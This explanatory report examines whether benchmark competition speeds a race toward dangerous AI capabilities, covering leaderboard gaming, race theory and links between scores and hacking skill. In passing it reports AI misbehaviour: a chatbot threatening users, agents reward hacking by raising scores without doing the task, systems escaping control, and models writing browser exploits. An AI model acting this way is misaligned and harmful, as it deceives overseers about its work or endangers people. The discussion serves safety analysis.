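# Benchmark competition in machine learning and the risk of a race toward dangerous AI capabilities

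## The worry and the four claims it rests on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with fixed data and a scoring rule. The system with the best score is the "state of the art" until another beats it, and much of the field's progress has come from rivals trying to beat the best score. Some researchers fear that this competition now speeds up the development of capabilities that could contribute to mass harm, and leaves too little time to learn how to control them. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems do more of the work of improving code and other AI systems.

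### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split in two, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, where the problem is to identify the digit in each image. Builders may use one part of the images, the training data, however they like. They then run their program on the other part, the held-out test, and measure the share of digits it identifies correctly. The leaderboard ranks programs by that share. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

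The test images are kept out of training because a program could memorise every training image with its label, score perfectly on those, and still fail on new handwritten digits. The test score predicts performance on new digits only if the test images had no influence on the program, are drawn at random from the kind of digits the program is meant to read, and are numerous enough that chance has little effect on the score.

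These conditions do not always hold in practice. Builders test a system, adjust it, and test it again on the same data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this reuse appears to void the statistical guarantee. Organisers of machine learning competitions keep a test set secret and rank entrants on it. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, create a further problem because they train on huge amounts of text from the internet, and outsiders cannot check whether a given model's training data included the test. A worse model "may have simply crammed better", as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

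Luck can also raise a top score. When many systems score close together, the leader is probably lucky in the questions it was tested on as well as good, so its score overstates its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), an analysis of 14 benchmarks, reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose 13 times during 2025, and that 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation in the current leaders' scores.

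Present-day leaderboards can be more complex than MNIST's. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Some of the nine test AI agents, which are models set up to take many steps toward a goal, such as writing and running code. One of these tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the agent's change. Since October 2026, private test sets or held-out answers have made up 60% of the index, a majority for the first time. When that version came out, Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, led with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. A one-point lead is small, given that the correction for luck at the top exceeded one percentage point on half of the benchmarks in *SOTA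 or Luck?*, though an average of nine tests should be steadier than any one of them.

### What a higher score brings

The most direct reward is publication. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe what Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, that a new method is justified largely by beating the state of the art. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) counts state-of-the-art performance as a key factor in peer reviewers' decisions and cites critics who think this discourages new ideas.

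Benchmarks have been tied to funding from early on. In the late 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA adopted shared tests to judge whether the work it funded was making progress. Private investors also look at scores. When PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, rated how durable Anthropic's advantage over competitors was, it cited a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. PitchBook also considered revenue and customer retention, so its rating is not good evidence that the score brought in investment.

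The evidence on customers is mixed. Companies often rely on leaderboards when they choose a model, according to *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation between rank and commercial adoption. But better models would rank higher and sell better even if no buyer looked at a leaderboard. When Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they pick models themselves, seven named recommendations from people they knew as the main factor, and five had barely been aware of leaderboards, though corporate buyers may choose differently.

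The link between leaderboard position and hiring is even looser. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists access to the best talent among the rewards of reaching a key capability first. That is different from topping a leaderboard, but an engineer deciding where to work may well treat the top position as a sign that a developer got there first.

### Three kinds of race

A race, in the sense that matters for safety, is a competition with a separate reward for being ahead of rivals, which tempts each competitor to give up caution for speed. Writers on AI use "race" for at least three contests.

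Researchers compete for scores, with papers, jobs and reputation at stake. In the 2010s the contest centred on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and Hardt recalls serious rivalry over telling a Blenheim Spaniel from a Welsh Springer. A team that hurries may produce bad science, but it is hard to see how that endangers anyone outside the field.

Companies compete for customers and investment. Frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the highest level of general ability, matter most here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Microsoft, whose chief executive said "A race starts today" when launching an AI-powered search engine in February 2023. Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened to harm users. A Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry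 at that moment about things the company could fix later.

States compete for power, and their leaders can come to see almost any risk as justified. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who put the chance of human extinction from an AI weapons programme at 10%, and the chance of losing a war without it at 99%. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their country might go ahead with the programme. The figures are invented, but both sides reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

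People conflate the three contests partly because the same benchmark score can matter in all of them. Hardt notes that chief executives now tell shareholders their score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, that one unexpected result on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world, and that language model benchmarks have gained geopolitical importance. Still, applying evidence from one contest to another requires an argument. Researchers' pursuit of higher scores is weak evidence about whether a company will skip a safety test, and a state building weapons in secret does not need a public ranking.

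Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study developers competing on relative scores. In their model, each developer divides its investment among skills such as mathematics and coding. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted across the skills, minus what it invested. Their data come from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, and the top of the ranking grew more crowded, but each developer kept its own strengths. The model can explain where developers put their effort, but not whether they become less careful, because the payoff contains no term for safety.

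### Where the worry came from

The idea of a race to the bottom on AI safety draws heavily on economists' studies of firms racing for patents. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, took their definition of a technological race from a 1985 paper by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro. Under that definition, companies are in a race when they compete to develop something and the first to succeed earns the most.

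Askell and colleagues argue that safety work takes time and money, so if coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its expected place by cutting that work and moving faster. That lowers its rivals' expected places and gives them a reason to cut safety work too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. Each would have preferred that all of them stay careful, but none had a reason to stay careful alone. Askell and colleagues also think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and they note that in such races a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. If that is right, the crowding at the top that Raman and colleagues found is worrying, even though their model leaves safety out.

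The strength of the argument depends on how much a company gains from being first, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A company that enters late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists hold that late entrants often do better. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. They present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and do not predict that AI will follow them.

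In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list races among the ways AI could lead to human extinction. They describe two teams, each hoping to gain wealth or power from its system and each tempted to move resources away from safety even if it understands the dangers. They class this as a hazardous social condition, one that makes other disasters more likely. A team in a hurry is more likely to miss that its system has become too powerful to stop, or that the system's behaviour is incompatible with human survival. It is also more likely to let the system escape or be stolen, because good security takes time.

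In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues used stronger language. They named races as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk, and wrote that failing to stop them would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a disaster from which humanity could not recover. Their evidence comes largely from other industries. Ford, under pressure from imports, planned to develop the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing, competing with Airbus, released an updated airliner after inadequate testing, and two crashes killed 346 people. These are real cases of haste under competition, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because they ended badly, and left out careful companies in competitive markets. Still, the Boeing crashes happened even though aviation also has regulators and liability, so the comparison with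 drug companies is less reassuring than it first seems.

In all of this writing, the prize is a product, a fortune or military power. A worry about benchmarks therefore requires further premises.

### The four claims

Spelled out, the worry comes to this:

1. The field rewards benchmark gains above other goals.
2. Benchmark gains bring dangerous capabilities with them.
3. Automation makes the loop of building, testing and improving faster.
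4. Rivalry makes the participants less careful.

The claim about rewards is partly about culture, which varies between fields. The language-processing researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those who worked on human–computer interaction, or on systems and privacy, reported no such pressure. The sample was only seven people, recruited largely through one Canadian university, so it settles little, but it is the right sort of evidence. The claim would be hard to defend if work that raises no benchmark score regularly earned publication, jobs and funding, or if companies mostly built what customers asked for and checked their rank afterwards.

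A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to make biological weapons, or acting beyond human control. Grey and Segerie argue that the same underlying improvements raise both benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities: a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs and changed its objective to reward toxicity. Within six hours, and without being given any new ability, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The claim cannot hold for every benchmark, since reading digits with 99.87% accuracy does not make a system more dangerous. It would fail more broadly if rising scores came mainly from luck, training to the test or narrow skills, or if results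 on direct tests of dangerous abilities stayed flat while general scores rose.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the claim about automation with a thought experiment in which an AI system can do world-class AI research. Its owner could run 10,000 copies, each working 100 times faster than a person, and might get decades of progress in a few months. This estimate assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the number and speed of the researchers. The gain could be much smaller if experiments still have to wait for computers, or if agents find ways to raise the score without improving the system. If AI did more and more of a company's research but new capabilities arrived no sooner, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

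The claim about carelessness is the one the early safety writers argued for. Participants in a race as defined above are only tempted to be careless, and people sometimes resist temptation. Evidence against the claim would include companies keeping the same tests and accepting the same delays when a rival caught up. It would also include signs that being first is worth little in AI, or that customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products enough to cancel the advantage. If companies without close rivals were equally hasty, rivalry could not explain the haste.

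The worry depends on three of these claims, and it fails if any one of them is false. If the field does not especially reward scores, then benchmarks measure the competition but do not drive it. Someone could still fear rivalry between companies, but reforming leaderboards would not reduce that rivalry. If scores can rise without dangerous capabilities, the contest may waste talent and money, but it threatens no one. And if participants stay careful under pressure, they will stop to do the safety work when a dangerous capability appears, however hard they compete otherwise.

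Automation is different because one could reject every forecast of self-improving AI and still accept Askell and colleagues' argument, which also applies to companies where people do the research themselves. Automation would leave less time for safety work. A three-month safety test is a tolerable delay when new models come out every two years, but a crippling one when they come out every few weeks.

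## What studies of the research field show about benchmark competition

The claim that machine learning rewards benchmark gains above other goals is the easiest of the four to check, because researchers publish their work and name the tests they used. Sociologists have studied these publications and interviewed researchers, and computer scientists have audited one of the most closely watched leaderboards. Their findings mostly support the claim for academic research. There is less evidence about companies, and much of it concerns their behavior on a single leaderboard.

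### How contests replaced trust

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the history of AI research from the 1950s to 2021. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA managers who introduced benchmarking, researchers at universities and companies, and critics of current methods. They also used archives and counted mentions of different methods in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

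For the first three decades, DARPA funded people more than projects. It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, then made grants of two to three million dollars a year to a small circle at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The grant managers often could not judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on a speaker's body language and nervousness, and on how the other grant holders in the room reacted. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving blocks in a simulated world, and promised to tackle harder ones later. In the 1980s, investors put large sums into "expert systems", programs that reasoned from facts and rules entered by hand, hoping to use them for jobs as hard as medical diagnosis. The programs failed at those jobs, and both the investment and the easy grants dried up.

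In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Each team's program would transcribe new recordings, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, also at DARPA, ran the first round in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's program followed rules about language, while a program from the company BBN used statistics to estimate which words a speaker had most likely said. Linguists had earlier dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering". BBN's program won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the following year, and BBN's program won decisively.

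The idea of a shared test predates DARPA's involvement. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition. He also mailed his data to other researchers. DARPA added money and the authority to choose the problem and the measure of success, and Koch and Peterson regard the resulting loss of independence as a decisive change. In most sciences, a result gains acceptance slowly, as reviewers and then other researchers weigh its accuracy, simplicity, cost and power to explain. A benchmark replaces this process with one number, usually predictive accuracy, which a funder can understand at once.

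Contests spread from speech to text and images, and companies began to sponsor them. Koch and Peterson write that the major machine learning venues eventually came to require a state-of-the-art score instead of theoretical novelty for acceptance, though a high score was never enough by itself. They come close to stating the claim about rewards directly, but their evidence is interviews and documents rather than a comparison of accepted and rejected papers.

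### How one method crowded out the others

Benchmarks did not narrow the field at first. For about 25 years after the first contest, researchers worked on several families of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and neural networks. Because datasets were small and computers slow, the methods reached similar accuracy, and each was popular for a time. Reviewers and theorists also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so programs got credit for learning from little data. Tables that report accuracy alone have since largely replaced those plots.

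The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as that of a network from 1989, but its builders trained it on graphics chips, which let them increase the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, from about 10,000 to 60 million. Other methods could not use the chips or large datasets as well. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply. Koch and Peterson estimate that the number of papers on other methods stayed flat, so those methods' share of the field shrank.

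Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which produces a lot but reduces diversity. They explain it partly by career incentives. A researcher who needs a top score and has limited resources does best to start from the current top-scoring model and change it slightly. Companies had a similar reason to prefer "scaling", which means training ever larger networks on ever more data. A scientist at Apple told them that a breakthrough is unpredictable, but with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement. Scaling is also expensive, which gave the largest companies more influence over what the field worked on. In 2022 the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

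The field gave up some understanding in exchange. Nobody can tell why a network gives a particular answer by reading its billions of parameters, and theory fell behind practice. Noam Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the network design that most language models use. He ended one paper by attributing the success of his designs to "divine benevolence".

It is hard to know how much of this to blame on benchmarks. The field stayed varied through 25 years of contests, which suggests that contests alone do not produce a monoculture. Deep learning might also have won under any system of evaluation because it worked so much better on problems people cared about. Koch and Peterson cannot rule this out, since they have no comparison field with the same chips and data but no benchmarks. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on influence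 in both directions. Benchmarks favoured deep learning because large networks excel at accuracy, and deep learning entrenched benchmarks because opaque networks are hard to judge in any other way. This account seems better, and it implies that abolishing leaderboards today would not bring back the older ways of judging research, because reviewers would still be unable to see why a network works.

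### Fewer datasets, then a scatter of them

The field also came to rely on fewer datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues studied this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They used the public catalogue Papers With Code to examine how 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces, used datasets between 2015 and 2020.

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was within each task, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. The coefficient is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if researchers used five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, the average difference would be 24 and the average use 20, so the coefficient would be 24/40, or 0.60. The median across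 tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task's research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language processing.

Researchers kept making new datasets, but other researchers often didn't use them. In more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of papers used datasets made for a different task, and only 7.49% of image generation papers tested their systems on datasets made for that task. Twelve institutions had created the datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

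Some of this is justified, because large datasets are expensive and systems are easier to compare when they are tested on the same dataset. But Koch also suspects social pressure. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), he said that researchers who know of a more suitable dataset may still have to use a famous one for their paper to seem legitimate. The study measured how often datasets were used, not why, so it doesn't show how common this is. In *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (2023), a short summary of the same work, Koch also stressed that the study had not tested for the possible harms he worried about, such as a false sense of progress.

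These figures describe academic papers from before the chatbot era. Companies now announce many of the most important results in press releases and blog posts, and their choice of benchmarks is far less uniform. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Only a few were widely used, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

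This does not necessarily mean that the earlier trend has reversed, because product announcements and research papers serve different purposes. Baack and colleagues think that developers choose benchmarks largely to tell a story about their position in the market. If so, companies care a great deal about showing impressive scores, but they do not all compete on the same benchmarks. A developer that falls behind on one can often find another on which it leads.

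### Publishing the best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could choose among their own results on a public leaderboard, although they could not choose the test. The study examined LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, which uses a method called the Bradley–Terry model to convert visitors' votes into ratings. Under this method, the chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, excluding ties.

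Singh and colleagues combined several sources of data on about two million of these contests, which took place between January 2024 and April 2025 and involved 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main arena leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images, and Google had 10. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from university laboratories and believe that only certain developers knew the option existed.

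A developer that publishes only the best of several results will tend to overstate its model's rating, even if it doesn't cheat in any other way. This is a form of the winner's curse. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions, each with a true rating of 1,200, and that the limited number of votes gives each measured rating a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A version picked in advance would score 1,200 on average. But the highest of ten such errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so a developer that publishes only its best result can expect a rating of about 1,215. The expected inflation is about 6 points with two versions and about 20 with 27.

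A rating in the arena can realistically be off by 10 points. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the organisers, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two versions that differed, which received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

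The 17-point gap between the identical copies in one experiment is pure luck and should shrink as more people vote. The 38-point gap between the different versions in the other may partly reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the answers, and that part would last. Secrecy aside, testing many versions and releasing the most popular one is ordinary product development. It is unfair to let only some developers do this, and to treat the winner's first rating as an unbiased measurement.

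The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Singh and colleagues could not see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained. Their simulations do not settle the question, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and they say that their own experience of submitting models prompted the study. This conflict of interest is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, but it does not change the fact that picking the best of several scores tends to inflate the result.

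Large developers also received more of the questions that visitors asked. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the arena, while 83 models with openly available parameters together received less than a third. To measure how much this data helped, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of arena data from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test resembling the arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The experiment does not prove that Google or OpenAI trained on their arena data, but a developer that wanted a higher rank could get one by doing so, without making its model much better at anything else.

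Meta prepared 27 model versions for one leaderboard, which is hard to explain unless it cared about its position there. The arena study is therefore the best evidence that companies, and not only academics, seek scores for their own sake. It is weaker evidence on whether companies neglect other goals to climb the ranking, because developers usually end up with several candidate models anyway and entering them all takes little extra work.

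### What researchers make of the rankings

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists: five doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers and one master's student. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. One researcher conducted the interviews, sorted the transcripts into themes, and sent each person a summary to correct.

The main finding was that participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. Seven of the eight knew that developers can tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark, and one mentioned Meta's conduct with Llama 4. They still treated rankings as a rough guide to which models were worth trying. The paper reports this pattern in all eight, but its chart records scepticism in only six. Some participants had barely heard of leaderboards, so it is odd to say they continued to rely on them. The pattern is more convincing for those who knew the rankings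 well. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed tests, although Singh and colleagues found problems with the best-known ranking of that kind.

The interviews also suggest why only the language-processing researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art. Their reviewers expect it, which one interviewee called a "tradition". One researcher described reviewers asking why a paper had not used a larger model, when no university group could have afforded to. Reviewers in human–computer interaction accept older models, and those in systems and privacy judge work by its proofs and guarantees. The pressure to chase scores therefore seems to come from the customs of a particular field. There were too few interviews to establish this, but it agrees with Koch and Peterson's history, in which a funder brought the custom in from outside.

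Researchers may compete on benchmarks for the excitement as well as for their careers. In *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary in the journal *Digital Society*, Campolo (2025) argues that benchmarking both disciplines and excites researchers. He relies on the recollections of Mark Liberman, a linguist who watched the early DARPA contests. At first researchers resented being graded by funders, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade. Soon they were running the test themselves every time they changed their program. Liberman compared this cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it "addictive".

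Campolo also argues that benchmarks lead people to expect each improvement to resemble the last, because researchers make a harder benchmark whenever systems approach the maximum score, and the sequence of records continues. In his view, this makes the field less interested in the future than it appears, because the "state of the art" is only the current record, not a goal that someone could reach. He offers both arguments as hypotheses and has no new data. If he is right about motivation, changing how universities hire or how conferences select papers would weaken the competition less than reformers hope, since an instant score is rewarding even when nobody else sees it. The competition would also have no natural end if researchers kept replacing exhausted benchmarks with harder ones.

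### The case for benchmarks

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt lists critics' objections, including that benchmarks perpetuate social biases and give large companies an advantage, and replies, "All of this is true." But he also calls it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress, and he finds it puzzling that they have worked so well. His group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems raises the same puzzle on its research page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, saying it is unclear why a benchmark should rank systems reliably after researchers have used it repeatedly.

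Statistical theory gives good reason to expect that repeated testing on the same benchmark will raise scores without improving the systems. If 1,000 programs answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random, each will score close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. A researcher who sees only these scores, not the correct answers, can reverse all the answers of every program that scored below half, then combine the 1,000 programs by majority vote on each question. The combined program will score about 60% on this test but would still score about 50% on new questions. Researchers who adjust their systems after each result are doing something similar by accident, and thousands have done so for years on popular benchmarks.

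In practice, reusing the same test set seems to have done much less damage than theory predicts. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Existing systems scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but they stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old images, the latest systems should have lost the most. Recht and his colleagues concluded that scores fell probably because the new images were a little harder.

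This is strong evidence that a decade of competition over ImageNet produced real improvement. It is weaker support for today's leaderboards, because ImageNet's competitors trained their models on the same images and published their methods, whereas a language model may have been trained on the test itself. A reliable ranking also doesn't resolve the complaint about narrowing, since a benchmark can correctly identify the best system and still lead everyone to work on the same kind of system.

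In *Position: Ideas Should Be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that a benchmark score shows that a system works but not why, particularly when its builders have changed several things at once. He also thinks reviewers tend to mistake size and complexity for depth, so small groups with sharp ideas struggle to publish them. He proposes that researchers start from an idea about how learning works, predict a visible sign of it in a modern network, and design an experiment to look for that sign.

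One of his examples is mixup, a method of training a network on blends of two images. It is meant to teach the network to behave smoothly between the examples it has seen. If it works this way, the network's output should change along a roughly straight line as one image gradually fades into another. A researcher can check this with a modest computer and without beating a benchmark record.

Diaz-Rodriguez says he is not against benchmarks, and he and Hardt disagree less than it may seem. Hardt's defence is about whether scores identify better systems, while Diaz-Rodriguez worries about what researchers fail to learn when they pursue little besides high scores. Diaz-Rodriguez presents no data on how often reviewers reject good ideas for lack of a high score. His own examples are well-known papers, two of them mainly about theory, which shows that the field sometimes rewards work that tops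 no leaderboard. The claim about rewards is therefore too strong if it means that only high scores count, but it is more defensible as a description of the usual and safest route to publication.

### Competition in another science

None of the studies so far isolates the effect of competition. The best comparison for that comes from structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of how well each published structure fits the experimental data. They reasoned that the most promising proteins would attract the most rivals, and that fear of losing the race would make scientists rush.

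As predicted, scientists finished the structures with the most potential sooner, and those structures were of lower quality. Because important proteins might be harder to study, Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects, who had less to gain from publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's importance and poor quality was much weaker. This is consistent with competition causing the haste, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would give because scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

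Competing to publish a protein structure is only partly like competing for a benchmark record. The first team to publish a structure permanently takes much of the credit, whereas anyone can beat a top score later, so a machine learning researcher who waits a month loses less. But the biologists rushed even though their archive measures quality and publishes the results. Machine learning has no comparable record of how carefully a system was built, and a leaderboard shows only the system's score.

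Studies of the research field have not documented danger from benchmark competition. Researchers usually attribute other kinds of harm to benchmark culture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, mentions breaches of privacy and copyright, distress among badly paid data workers, and heavy energy use. The loss of understanding that Koch and Peterson describe is closer to a safety problem, because systems that people cannot explain are harder to check. However, Koch and Peterson did not measure whether larger networks were more dangerous.

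The effect on speed is also unclear. Koch believes that benchmarks made research faster, because a score takes less time to assess than an argument, and concentrating money and talent on scaling probably brought capable models sooner. Progress does not speed up when a developer enters 27 versions of a model and publishes the one that happened to score highest, or when an AI agent raises its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Competition for scores can therefore speed up progress and waste effort at the same time, and researchers cannot tell the two effects apart by counting papers, datasets and leaderboard entries.

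## Whether higher benchmark scores bring dangerous capabilities

The claim that benchmark gains bring dangerous capabilities rests on an overlap of skills. To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner never permitted). That takes reading and writing code, following a plan over many steps and learning from failed attempts. Coding benchmarks reward the same skills because customers want models that can do a software engineer's work. An agent repairing a fault and an attacker abusing it would both start by understanding how the program goes wrong. Biology has a similar overlap, since summarising research, planning an experiment and working out why it failed are useful for making both vaccines and weapons.

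In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks and attributes any skill in that area to general gains. Opus 5 still wrote working exploits for a version of the Firefox browser in 131 of 250 attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account.

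### How closely scores move together

If general gains spread across skills, scores on tests of different skills should rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models ranked on 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The typical pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73. Correlations were almost as high between benchmarks from different fields (median 0.68) as between benchmarks from the same field (median 0.79).

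Other researchers estimate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor could explain. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and reports that one factor could explain 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models and 5 benchmarks.

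These percentages add less to the correlations than they seem to. If *m* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component captures a share of (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. With 10 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, that is (1 + 9 × 0.73)/10, or about 76%. A "general factor" of that size largely restates the fact that scores rise together and does not explain why.

Comparing models from different years also exaggerates the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark covering models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with almost any other, since the newest models are better at nearly everything. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing only frontier models, and still finds that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation. However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming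 test and a test of hard general knowledge, though some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three partly separate abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

A benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by building a stronger model, then present the result as progress on safety. The study dealt with tests of desirable properties, so it is not direct evidence about dangerous ones.

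Why benchmark scores rise together matters for safety. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in a second, weaker component of the scores, nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 models were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, as one might expect from a company that concentrated on coding.

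If skills are deeply linked, nobody could build a model that was excellent at programming but bad at hacking. A developer could leave a dangerous skill untrained if the link is contingent, meaning that it depends on what developers choose to train. But developers already train the skills closest to the dangerous ones, because they sell coding agents to software companies and research assistants to biologists. The claim that higher benchmark scores bring dangerous capabilities therefore holds for hacking in both cases, though if the link is contingent, a record score on a mathematics or vision benchmark would add little to the danger.

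A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests that higher benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities are linked, but only loosely. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Opus 5 scored 160.7 on it and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 88.4% of the Firefox attempts, against 52.4% for Opus 5. The two models gained partial control of the program at similar rates, 90.0% for Mythos 5 and 87.2% for Opus 5. The general index therefore did not reflect a large difference in the models' ability to finish an attack.

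### Hacking ability and the general trend

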